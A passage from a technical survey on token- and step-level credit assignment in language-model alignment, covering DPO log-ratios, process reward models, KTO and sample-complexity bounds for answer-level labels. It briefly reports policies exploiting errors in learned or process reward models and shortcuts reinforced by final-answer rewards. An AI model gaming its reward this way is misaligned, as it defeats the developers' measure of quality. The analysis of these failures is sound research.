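| ", not Melbourne." | +0.045 | −0.247 |
| Total | +0.283 | −0.717 |

The totals differ by 1, as they should. Most of the bad answer's penalty falls on "Sydney", and the rest falls on the ending, where the model could have corrected the mistake but didn't. The optimal policy writes "Canberra" about 80% of the time.

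These values do not determine the original token-level rewards. One scheme might subtract a point at the word "Sydney", and another might subtract it at the end of every answer that contains "Sydney". Both give every answer the same total, so they lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

### What finite data leave open

Knowing the preferences between all possible answers perfectly would determine the probability of every answer, and therefore every next-token probability. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those answers. Each pair gives training a single number to fit, which is the difference between two sums that may have hundreds of terms each. If every bad answer in the data says "Sydney" and also mentions a harbour, it is impossible to tell from the labels which of the two was the mistake. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how close the learned values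 come to the true ones depends on the training data.

Their evidence is one illustrative example. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's token log-ratios changed mostly at the two errors.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a DPO-trained model scoring a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The model gave large rewards to line breaks in both solutions, but not to the dollar amounts that made one right and the other wrong.

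One can also test the value-function interpretation by searching for answers with high probability under the DPO-trained model, since these should have a high learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that keeping the five most probable partial answers at each token raised the win rate of their summaries by 10 to 15%. Wider searches produced much longer summaries that won less often, which suggests that the searches exploited errors in the learned reward.

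*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests the log-ratios on a larger scale by using them to decide which tokens to train on. When GPT-4 scored individual tokens in 1,000 examples, about 36% of the tokens in preferred answers accounted for 80% of the reward. The method, SePO, trains a small model with DPO and computes its log-ratio for every token in the dataset. A larger policy then trains only on the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each preferred answer and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected answer.

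A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with SePO won 14.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, after an adjustment for length, compared with 7.8% when trained with DPO. Better credit assignment explains little of this difference, because SePO also uses a different loss, which averages over tokens and has no reference model. When the researchers kept that loss and varied the share of selected tokens, the win rate reached 14.8% with half the tokens and stayed near 14.7% with more. Many tokens can therefore be left out, but leaving them out did not clearly improve quality.

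SePO's results also suggest that a token-level reward learned from too few whole-answer judgements can make a policy worse. The full dataset had 61,135 pairs. When the small model trained on less than 40% of them, the tokens it chose left the smallest policy worse than before training. The threshold was 50% for the policy with 7 billion parameters and 70% for the one with 13 billion.

### Step rewards from answer labels

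In many tasks, the answer divides naturally into steps longer than a token, such as the lines of a calculation. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Training a process reward model usually requires a label for every step. People can supply these labels, or a program can continue the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right result.

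*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids step labels by training an outcome reward model whose score is β times a log-ratio. Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, adding up the terms for one step gives that step's reward. The training loss can be DPO or, for single labels, cross-entropy, which is BCO's loss without the shift and prompt weights.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, this implicit process reward model outperformed one trained on automatically generated step labels, using less than 1/38 of the training data. The cross-entropy version worked even with a single answer per problem. Adding step labels didn't improve results further, although the labels were machine-made and more accurate ones might have helped.

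*FreePRM* (2025) uses a cruder method, giving every step the label of the whole answer. In the earlier twenty-step example, about 92% of the steps in a bad answer would be correct but labeled "bad". *FreePRM* therefore adds a buffer probability for uncertain steps, so that the model does not have to classify each one as right or wrong.

Rewarding only final results can also improve a model's ability to check individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after such training, models from several families scored higher on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. The improvement was more stable in a model that already tended to check its work step by step.

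### Separate value models

Chen and colleagues attribute the misplaced credit in DPO to using the same network to generate text and score tokens. A token's log-ratio reflects the probability the policy assigns to it, and a confident model can assign high probability to a wrong number. Their Q-RM is a separate network that takes a partial answer and one candidate token and returns a score. It is trained on pairs of good and bad answers, with a loss that compares the average token scores of the two. To reduce computation, the derivation assumes that an ideal model would assign nearly all the probability to one next token at every point.

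Nine models wrote 108 solutions to each problem, and each discordant pair matched a solution labeled correct with one labeled incorrect. Chen and colleagues then used the token scores as rewards in online training of a 3-billion-parameter model, with two standard algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. The table gives the model's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, which was 45.3% before this training.

| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
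|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| Implicit process rewards | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| Log-ratios of a DPO-trained model | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter network and trained on the same pairs, so Q-RM had no extra labels. The two rewards based on log-ratios did little better than a single score under PPO and worse under REINFORCE. A reward model that ranks finished solutions well, as in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, does not necessarily provide useful rewards for training. On the GSM8K data, Q-RM was less accurate than the whole-answer model at telling right from wrong solutions, yet training with it produced a better policy.

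However, the comparison with PPO exaggerates the benefit of token scores. RLOO, which samples several answers to each problem and compares their whole-answer scores, reached 50.3%. Ordinary DPO, trained on the fixed pairs without sampling answers, reached 49.0%.

A different design keeps whole-answer scores as targets but loosens the demand on single tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compare two losses for a network that predicts a value V_t after each token of an answer with reward R:

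- token by token: average over t of (V_t − R)²
- in aggregate: (average over t of V_t − R)²

The token-by-token loss makes every prediction match the final reward, even after the opening words, when the outcome is still uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that this loss produced almost uniform values. Under the aggregate loss, only the average prediction has to match the reward, so some tokens can have high values and others low ones.

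They used both networks to steer models as the models wrote, making tokens with higher predicted values more likely. An independent reward model scored a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to 100 harmful requests. The average score was −6.5 without steering, 13.0 with the token-by-token network and 16.3 with the aggregate one. On 100 ordinary requests, the averages were 1.8, 3.1 and 5.5. They used a reward model's scores as the training targets, but either loss could use labels of 0 and 1 instead.

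In theory, the token-by-token loss has the better guarantee. With unlimited data, minimizing squared error brings each prediction to the average reward of all answers that begin the same way, which is what a value should be. The aggregate loss has many solutions even then. For an answer of two tokens with a reward of 1, values of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, but so do 0.2 and 1.8. Which solution training finds depends on the network. Hu and colleagues found that the values fell where they had deliberately damaged part of an answer, which is some evidence that the network finds a sensible solution.

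### Extra evidence about parts of an answer

Other methods add information that the whole-answer label lacks. This is convenient for programs, because a computer can test their parts separately. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a known solution as several functions and write tests for each. The model in training then writes its own version of each function. They swap each version into the known solution and run that function's tests, and they run the usual tests on the model's complete program.

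The loss is the KTO term for the whole program plus a KTO term for each function, computed from the log-ratios of that function's tokens. The method is offline. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 10.1% of BigCodeBench Hard problems at the start, 11.5% after ordinary KTO and 12.8% with function labels. The benchmark has 148 problems, so the model solved two more with function labels than with ordinary KTO. On LiveCodeBench the score rose from 11.6% to 12.7%. The gains are small, but they appeared on both benchmarks in each of three training runs.

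A repair experiment gives stronger evidence that the function labels identify the faulty code. Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions in failing programs that had failed their own tests with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

The most useful labels contradicted the result for the whole program, such as a label marking a function as faulty in a program that passed. When the researchers removed these conflicts, the gain on BigCodeBench Hard disappeared. Training on labels from a language model gave worse results than training on labels from tests. The model agreed with the tests on 94% of the failing functions but on only 52% of the passing ones.

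Where a process reward model exists, developers can use its step scores to reward individual tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in the step's score when a meaningless padding token replaces it. Replacing every token in turn would be slow, so they estimate all the influences at once from the gradient of the score. Each token receives the step's full reward plus a bonus proportional to its influence, and the bonuses for a step add up to half of that reward.

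Across seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% with a reward for the final answer only, 50.6% with step rewards added and 53.8% with token rewards. Dividing the reward within steps raised the average slightly more than adding step rewards did. This is surprising because the average bonus in a 100-token step is only 0.5% of the step's reward. Presumably a few tokens receive most of the bonus. The rule also ignores the direction of a token's influence, so a token that lowered the score of a good step still earns a bonus. A version that took direction into account did worse, at 52.6%.

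When an answer receives several rewards, each may depend on different words. For example, a missing tag should lower the reward for format, and a wrong column name in a database query should lower the reward for correctness. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the relevant tokens by having the model reread its answer twice. One reading includes the information behind a reward, such as the error message or the reference query, and the other leaves it out. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two readings receive more of that reward.

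When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write database queries, this method gave an average accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 71.6% when each reward was spread evenly over the answer. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each answer removed the gain, and using one set of weights for all the rewards kept about 60% of it. The gains were larger on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, where two models trained on prompts with five to thirteen separate requirements improved by 2.4 and 3.2 percentage points. In a test of calling software tools, which used only two rewards, final accuracy hardly changed, but the model learned the required format much sooner.

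The approach only works if the reason for a reward can be written down, for example as an error message or a stated requirement. If an answer is just labeled "good" for helpfulness, the model has no explanation to reread.

### Is a reward for the whole answer enough?

The case for step labels goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), which released PRM800K, a large set of human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that paper showed that supervising steps can improve mathematical reasoning. It left open whether the labels have to come from people. Chen and colleagues trained a step-level model on PRM800K and used it as a reward on MATH. The policy peaked at 28.2%, compared to 31.6% when the reward came from Q-RM, which learned only from whole-answer judgements.

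*VeriGate* (2026) points out that a process reward model, which scores each step, is a trained network, so it can be biased and a policy can learn to exploit it, whereas a reliable check of the final answer is hard to cheat. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), step rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning, while rewarding only the final answer can reinforce shortcuts that happen to give the right result.

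*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection. Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of unknown token-level rewards. A token cannot affect the rewards that came before it, so ideally its weight in training would leave them out. The paper proves that including them doesn't change the average gradient, because they add the same constant to the reward of every possible next token. Whole-answer rewards therefore give the same average gradient as the true token-level rewards would.

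The proof requires answers sampled from the current policy. Suppose the policy writes token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, and every answer has a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The gradient on A's raw score is +0.2 when A occurs and −0.8 when B occurs, which averages to 0.8 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.8 = 0. In a fixed dataset where A and B are equally common, the average is 0.5 · 0.2 − 0.5 · 0.8 = −0.3, so training would still push the policy towards the dataset's frequencies. Offline methods such as DPO and DRO avoid this by subtracting a second answer or a learned baseline, so He and colleagues' theorem is not evidence for or against them.

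Even in online training, an estimate that is correct on average can be very noisy. Suppose a phrase raises the chance of a good label from 50% to 52%. It would take about 5,000 answers with the phrase and 5,000 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. He and colleagues concede that using one sampled answer leaves considerable error, and propose an algorithm that samples several continuations from selected points in each answer.

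They also ask whether methods with token-level rewards succeed because they assign credit more finely or because they bring in extra information. The function tests clearly add information, and so do the reference queries that Zhai and colleagues' model rereads. The step rewards in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) may add information too. A data-analysis agent did better with them than with rewards for final results alone, which left its choices less varied and its progress stalled after about 200 training steps. Q-RM is better evidence that finer credit itself helps, because it beat a whole-answer model that had learned from the same pairs.

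Most of this evidence concerns mathematics and code, where one wrong step can ruin an answer. Chen and colleagues also tested Q-RM on the three attributes in QA-Feedback. It scored higher than a whole-answer reward under PPO on relevance (0.55 against 0.47) and completeness (0.55 against 0.53), and the same on factuality (0.68). On AlpacaEval, Q-RM won 27.2% of comparisons and the whole-answer reward 24.5%, each with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

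## How many labelled answers are needed

A good-or-bad label carries at most one bit of information, while the answer it judges may contain several hundred token choices. Several theorems describe how the number of labels needed depends on H, the number of steps in a trajectory, and ε, the permitted gap in average quality between the best policy and the learned one. A step can be a token, a line of a proof or an action by an agent. Most of these results describe the worst case among problems that satisfy certain assumptions, so a typical problem may need far fewer labels.

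### Learning by trial and error

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, start with numerical scores. They assume that each step has an unknown average reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and that the learner sees only a trajectory's score, which is the sum of its step rewards. Each trajectory then gives one noisy linear equation in the average rewards. If two trajectories differ in a single action, the difference between their scores estimates the difference between two step rewards. With enough varied trajectories, ordinary least squares recovers the step rewards that affect the choice of policy.

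Efroni and colleagues' learner works online and chooses what to try next. With S states, A actions and a known environment, its total shortfall over n trajectories grows as S·A·H·√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per trajectory shrinks as 1/√n. The algorithm with this guarantee is too slow to run on large problems, and a faster one has a somewhat worse bound. They also warn that plain policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of trajectories in proportion to their scores, can need a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with H when good ones are hard to find by chance.

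Chatterji and colleagues replace the score with a single good-or-bad label and drop the assumption that step rewards exist. Instead, each trajectory has d known features, and the probability of a good label is σ of a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights to all the labels so far, using cross-entropy and a small penalty on large weights.
2. Estimate from past trajectories how the environment responds to each action.
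3. Add a bonus to the predicted success of trajectories whose features or transitions are still unfamiliar.
4. Follow the policy with the highest sum of prediction and bonus, and collect one new label.

The bonus makes the learner explore where its estimates are still uncertain. The total shortfall again grows as √n, multiplied by terms that include √(κd) · d³. The factor κ grows roughly as e^B, where B is the largest possible size of the weights. It reflects the flat ends of σ, where nearly every label is the same and so gives little information about the score. Finding the best policy in the fourth step may be intractable. A version that needs less computation assumes that features are sums over steps and that suitable policies can explore every combination of features, but its shortfall grows slightly faster with n.

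These bounds prove that learning is possible, but they are too loose to use as estimates. With only ten features, √d · d³ is about 3,160. Even without κ and the other terms, the bound would require about a billion labels to guarantee an average shortfall below 0.1. The dependence on the number of states is also a problem for text, because every different beginning of an answer is a separate state.

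### Coverage as a number

An offline learner cannot collect new data, so its guarantee depends on what the dataset contains. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two measures of coverage in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* Let π be the policy of interest and μ the policy that generated the data.

- Trajectory coverage, C_traj, is the largest value of π's probability of a trajectory divided by μ's.
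- State–action coverage, C_sa, is the largest value of the same ratio for a single state and action at any one step.

Low numbers mean good coverage. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong action, and the state records only the step number. If the data come from random choices, the best policy takes each right action twice as often as it appears in the data, so C_sa = 2. But the full sequence of right actions has a probability of 1 in 2^20 in the data, so C_traj = 1,048,576.

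Earlier analyses of learning from whole-trajectory judgements generally depended on C_traj. Jia and colleagues prove that C_sa is enough if quality is a sum of step rewards. They assume that μ generates the trajectories independently, that the label is the exact total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is in a finite set R of candidates. The learner picks the candidate whose totals best fit the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of any policy's average quality is then wrong by at most a constant times

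H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Developers can use the fitted step rewards to fill in the missing rewards in the second half of the data, then run any offline algorithm that expects a reward after each step. In this sense, answer-level supervision is no harder than step-level supervision, up to a polynomial factor in H.

The result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel. The fitted reward might be far too high at one step and far too low at a later one, yet add up to the right total for every recorded trajectory. Jia and colleagues rule this out by looking at states that many trajectories pass through. If the total error before such a state differed from one beginning to another, no single ending could cancel the error for all of them, and some trajectories would have the wrong total.

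This argument applies only when different beginnings lead to the same state, which never happens when the state is the full text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state–action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage when text is written token by token. In the 20-step task, C_sa rises from 2 to 1,048,576 once the state records all previous actions. The improvement therefore applies most clearly to robots. For text, it requires a way to recognise when differently worded beginnings are equivalent, such as two partial proofs that establish the same facts.

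In alignment, trajectory coverage can be good even for very long answers. If the reference model wrote the data and the reward is 0 or 1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of each good answer by e^(1/β)/Z(x). This factor equals C_traj and is at most the smaller of e^(1/β) and 1/p, where p is the reference model's success rate. Answer length affects C_traj only by changing p, so in the earlier example with p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, C_traj is 3.24 whether the answer has ten tokens or a thousand.

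Jia and colleagues' guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every policy the network might represent, not just the optimal one, because DPO does not specifically avoid policies that the data cover poorly. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the term log |R| is about 11 billion, so the formula shows how the error changes with length and coverage but does not give a useful estimate of how many labels are needed.

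### When quality is a sum over steps

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine more exactly how many whole-trajectory labels are needed. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, so the total over H steps lies between 0 and H, and the label only has to equal this total on average. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits step rewards to the labels and evaluates each policy pessimistically, preferring low estimates of its value that still fit the data. It then shifts the policy towards the actions that look best under this evaluation. Because the evaluation is pessimistic, the data only have to cover the best policy.

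OPAC needs about H⁴ · C_sa/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee assumes that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, and that the functions used to predict future reward can represent the result of looking one step ahead. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, since some problems require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories even when C_sa is at most 2.

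Their hard problem uses a good-or-bad label. At every step, one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2. The data come from random choices, and the probability of a good label is the total reward divided by H. The H⁴ then follows in three steps:

1. Choosing the better action at one step raises the probability of a good label by only Δ/H. Detecting a difference that small takes about (H/Δ)² trajectories.
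2. With fewer trajectories, the learner gets a sizeable share of the steps wrong and loses a total of about ΔH. A shortfall of ε therefore corresponds to Δ = ε/H.
3. Substituting this value gives (H²/ε)² = H⁴/ε².

For 20 steps and a shortfall of one point (5% of the range), the number of trajectories is 160,000, up to a constant factor. In that case, each better action raises the chance of a good label by a quarter of a percentage point. With 500 steps and the same percentage shortfall, the number rises to 100 million.

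Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for learners that see a reward after every step. The worst-case bound for whole-trajectory labels is H times larger, or 20 times in this example. The two bounds come from different hard problems, and the gap on a single problem can be larger. In the two-action problem, a good-or-bad label on every step would reveal the difference Δ directly, so about 1/Δ² = 400 trajectories would be enough instead of 160,000. For chains of reasoning, Guo (2026) derives a smaller ratio in *The Deterministic Horizon*, of order H/log H, or about 6.7 for 20 steps.

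#### Comparisons instead of scores

Ren and Xie obtain the same H⁴ rate when the data contain only Bradley–Terry comparisons between trajectories, up to factors that they treat as constants of the comparison model. These factors depend on γH, where γ measures how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality. With γ = 1 and H = 20, they multiply the bound on the number of comparisons by about a billion. This is because the judge nearly always prefers the better answer whether it is 10 points better or 20, so the comparisons give little information about the size of the gap. With γ = 1/20, the factor is still about 4,000 because each comparison is very noisy. Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons also has an exponential factor, which they consider a fundamental feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

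Making discordant pairs from separately labelled answers also requires extra labels, because two answers to a prompt often get the same label. With accurate labels, one discordant pair takes 4 labels on average if half of the answers are good, 11 if 10% are and 101 if 1% are. The theorem also assumes that pairs are chosen at random, whereas discordant pairs are chosen because their labels differ.

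### When every step has to be right

The picture changes completely if an answer is good only when every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that, in the worst case, any offline method then falls short of the best policy's success rate by at least

¼ · (1 − n / 2^(H−1)),

even if the environment is deterministic and C_sa is at most 2. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 3 × 10^29 for 100.

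The 20-step task shows why. If quality is a sum over the steps, a better action raises the chance of a good label whatever the other 19 actions are. But if every step has to be right, an action can change the label only when the other 19 are all right, which happens in random data once in 524,288 trajectories on average. In all other trajectories, the label is "bad" whichever action is taken.

Ren and Xie also identify scoring rules between these extremes that remain learnable. The number of trajectories in their bound grows in proportion to a coefficient that compares differences in step rewards with the resulting differences in final outcomes, for the two candidate rewards that are hardest to tell apart. This coefficient is at least 524,288 for the 20-step task with random data. The learner must also know the rule that combines the steps, and developers rarely know it for an attribute such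 as helpfulness.

#### What this means for a pretrained model

Language models aren't aligned on random strings in practice, so suppose the data for the 20-step task come from a reference model that takes the right action 97% of the time at each step, independently. It completes the task with probability 0.97^20, or 54%. Compared with random data, state–action coverage falls only from 2 to 1.03, while trajectory coverage falls from 1,048,576 to 1.8.

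With accurate labels, a single good trajectory reveals all 20 right actions. Finding one takes 1,048,576 attempts on average with random actions, but fewer than two with the reference model. The right actions are also easy to identify from the reference model's data when some labels are wrong. If the labeller marks 5% of bad trajectories as good and 10% of good ones as bad, then among 1,000 trajectories, about 30 have the wrong action at any given step, and only one or two of those are labelled good. About 510 of the other 970 are labelled good.

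A good reference model slows the exponential growth but does not remove it:

| Chance of the right action at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 success in 1,048,576 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 3 × 10^150 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 8 × 10^22 |
| 97% | 1 in 1.8 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 4.1 million |
| 99% | 1 in 1.2 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 150 |

A few difficult steps can make success as rare as a long sequence of steps can. If the reference model takes the right action only 0.1% of the time at one of the 20 steps and 97% of the time at the others, it succeeds once in about 1,800 attempts. With two such difficult steps, it succeeds once in about 1.7 million.

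The lower bound is also pessimistic about generalisation, since it assumes that the right action at one step reveals nothing about the right action at any other. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so learning one rule of algebra can correct many steps in many answers. Most prompts also have many good answers, not just one. However, the example assumes many labels for the same task, whereas a typical dataset has a few labels for each of thousands of prompts, so training relies on generalisation between prompts.

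The exponential bound therefore matters more for long proofs and agent tasks that the reference model almost never completes than for harmlessness on ordinary requests, where nearly every continuation is acceptable and the reference model usually succeeds. Labelling more of the same kind of data for those hard tasks will mostly add "bad" labels, so developers need a better source of trajectories or judgements of parts of them.

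### How far back a final label reaches

Even when success is common, later steps can hide the effect of an early one. A model may recover from a bad start or spoil a good one. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses this by grouping texts with the same meaning into one state. Let Δ² now be the statistical difference (a χ² divergence) that a right or wrong step t makes to the state immediately after it, and let η be the largest share of such a difference that can survive one further step. By the end of the answer, at most η^(H−t) · Δ² remains. With n labels, it is therefore possible to judge steps no further from the end than about

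log(nΔ²) / log(1/η).

Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. With a million labels and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of labels adds only 6.6 steps at η = 0.9. In the task where every step has to be right, a mistake is permanent and each later step fails 3% of the time, so η = 0.97 and the horizon is about 380 steps.

Emadi reconciles this limit with Jia and colleagues' polynomial bound by explaining that the polynomial bound assumes bounded coverage, whereas in these long processes the coverage ratio grows exponentially with H. The results also differ because Emadi's bound counts only the information in the final labels. A learner that can also recognise the intermediate states could first find out which late states lead to success and then work backwards.

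A step beyond the horizon also has little effect on the final result, at least while the model keeps writing in the same way. With a million labels, a difference too small to detect changes the success rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points, though the effects of many such steps can add up. If developers need the reasoning itself to be sound, final labels are the wrong measurement when an early mistake doesn't affect them, and collecting more won't help.

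Emadi tested the horizon formula on simulated chains of 40 steps, with 1,000 labels for each of the two possibilities. For η = 0.7, a classifier identified the right possibility 89% of the time one step from the end. It did no better than chance at about 23 or more steps from the end, close to the predicted limit of 26. The test did not involve a language model, for which η would have to be estimated.

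Sampling several continuations from the same point is a common way to get more labels, but it helps less when the outcomes are correlated. If any two outcomes have correlation ρ, W samples give only as much information as W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. On GSM8K problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, so 16 answers to one problem were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. This limit applies to averages over many problems. Samples from a single fixed prompt are independent, so they remain useful for estimating how often the model solves that problem.

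Judging an intermediate state restarts the signal's decay, because an early step then only has to affect the next checkpoint. If every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checkpoints work best. A 200-step task with a horizon of 110 steps needs only one checkpoint, at the midpoint. Developers who find final labels uninformative may therefore be able to add a judgement of the first half instead of labelling all 200 steps.

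## Experiments with labels, pairs and fresh samples

The bounds on the number of labels describe worst cases, so experiments are a better guide to what developers give up in practice. Developers choose whether to use labels when they could get pairs, and whether to train on a fixed dataset when the policy could write new answers and have them judged.

### Early comparisons of labels and pairs

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against good answers from the datasets. When the models had first been trained to imitate good answers, the two methods did about equally well. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The four Pythia models showed no difference between the methods. Models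 trained with DPO alone gave long, rambling answers and invented whole conversations. Much of KTO's lead may therefore come from depending less on the imitation step.

The best-known result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. MMLU tests general knowledge, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
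| Imitation only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

If the GSM8K scores come from about 200 questions, KTO's lead of 13.5 points is about 2.7 standard errors, and its lead of 10 points with one answer per prompt is about two. The second lead is more relevant to annotation budgets, because KTO then uses one label for each preference pair that DPO uses. The advantage is real but narrow, since MMLU and HumanEval scores hardly changed. DPO also barely improved on its starting model, so it may have been poorly tuned for this dataset.

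Ethayarajh and colleagues then discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama-7B, and raised the weight of the remaining ones to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO. With Mistral-7B and the OpenAssistant dataset, the win rates were 60.0% for DPO, 65.2% for KTO on all answers and 63.1% for KTO with one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points at 90% confidence, so the one-answer result shows that KTO did about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it was better.

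Jung and colleagues got a less favourable result for KTO. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, again with GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. Cross-entropy with BCO's shift beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. KTO's low learning rate may have hurt its results. However, KTO did well in the main comparisons by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who used DPO's default rate, which is usually even lower.

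Jung and colleagues also simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data by labelling an answer good if its helpfulness score was 5 and bad otherwise. They made a separate dataset from the answers of each of three chat models. BCO's prompt weights helped in all six combinations of trained model and dataset, while KTO failed to improve the smaller model on two of the three datasets. This test had no DPO baseline because each prompt had only one answer.

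The comparison of DRO with KTO also lacks a DPO baseline. Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models on UltraFeedback and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, compare the answers on five sets of 1,000 prompts. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO at 770 million parameters, but only 57.5% at 3 billion. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge testing few tasks and no large models.

This experiment may have hurt KTO in two ways besides giving DRO the full scores. An answer counted as good if it scored above its batch's average, so the same answer could be good in one batch and bad in another. KTO also did best with the largest of the three values of β tried, 5.0, so a larger value might have worked better.

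### What labels made from pairs can show

Nearly all the labels in these experiments came from pairs or scores. This is still common. For example, *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) tests methods for single labels on KTO Mix 14K, the unpaired version of a dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

Splitting pairs makes the task easier for KTO in one important respect, because it gives every prompt one good answer and one bad one, and so the same apparent success rate of 50%. Keeping one answer per prompt at random doesn't change this, because the prompt still gives no clue to the label. A baseline shared across prompts therefore hurts KTO less than it would with real labels. When Jung and colleagues made the labels depend on the type of prompt, KTO made the model worse on one type.

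But splitting pairs also mislabels many answers by any absolute standard, which puts KTO at a disadvantage that accurate labels would remove. The two effects oppose each other, and none of these experiments measures their sizes. The results do show that a loss for single labels can match a loss for pairs when it receives the same answers in a convenient form.

### Newer results

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO and KTO scored almost the same on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Averaged over eight task categories, KTO tied with DPO on SmolLM-3B at 4.70, and trailed it by 0.14 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.11 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Before this training, the models scored 4.84, 6.33 and 7.35 respectively, so KTO slightly lowered all three averages and DPO raised two of them by at most 0.12. Because neither method changed the scores much,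 the comparison cannot show which one learns more from its data.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found much larger effects in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one kind of material and tested them on another. In the summarisation task, they trained the models on preferences about Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a reference summary. The table gives Llama's win rates when both the imitation step and the later training used only Reddit data.

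| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

DPO beat KTO by 7 to 9 points on both kinds of text. On a question-answering task, the choice of method made little difference. On that task, the judge's verdicts matched people's 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

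The result was the opposite for safety, where the training data concerned cybercrime and the test prompts concerned violence. Without an imitation step, OLMo gave safe answers to 76.5% of the test prompts after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO may benefit from using unpaired labels, and they recommend KTO for safety when no synthetic data are available.

That recommendation depends heavily on how training starts. On Llama, KTO reached a safety score of 70.5% without the imitation step but only 35.5% after imitation training on the cybercrime data, close to the untrained model's 32.9%. The score also treats every answer that a moderation filter doesn't flag as safe, even if the answer is useless. The labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF's comparisons of which answer was safer, but the dataset's separate safety labels would have tested KTO better.

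#### Diffusion language models

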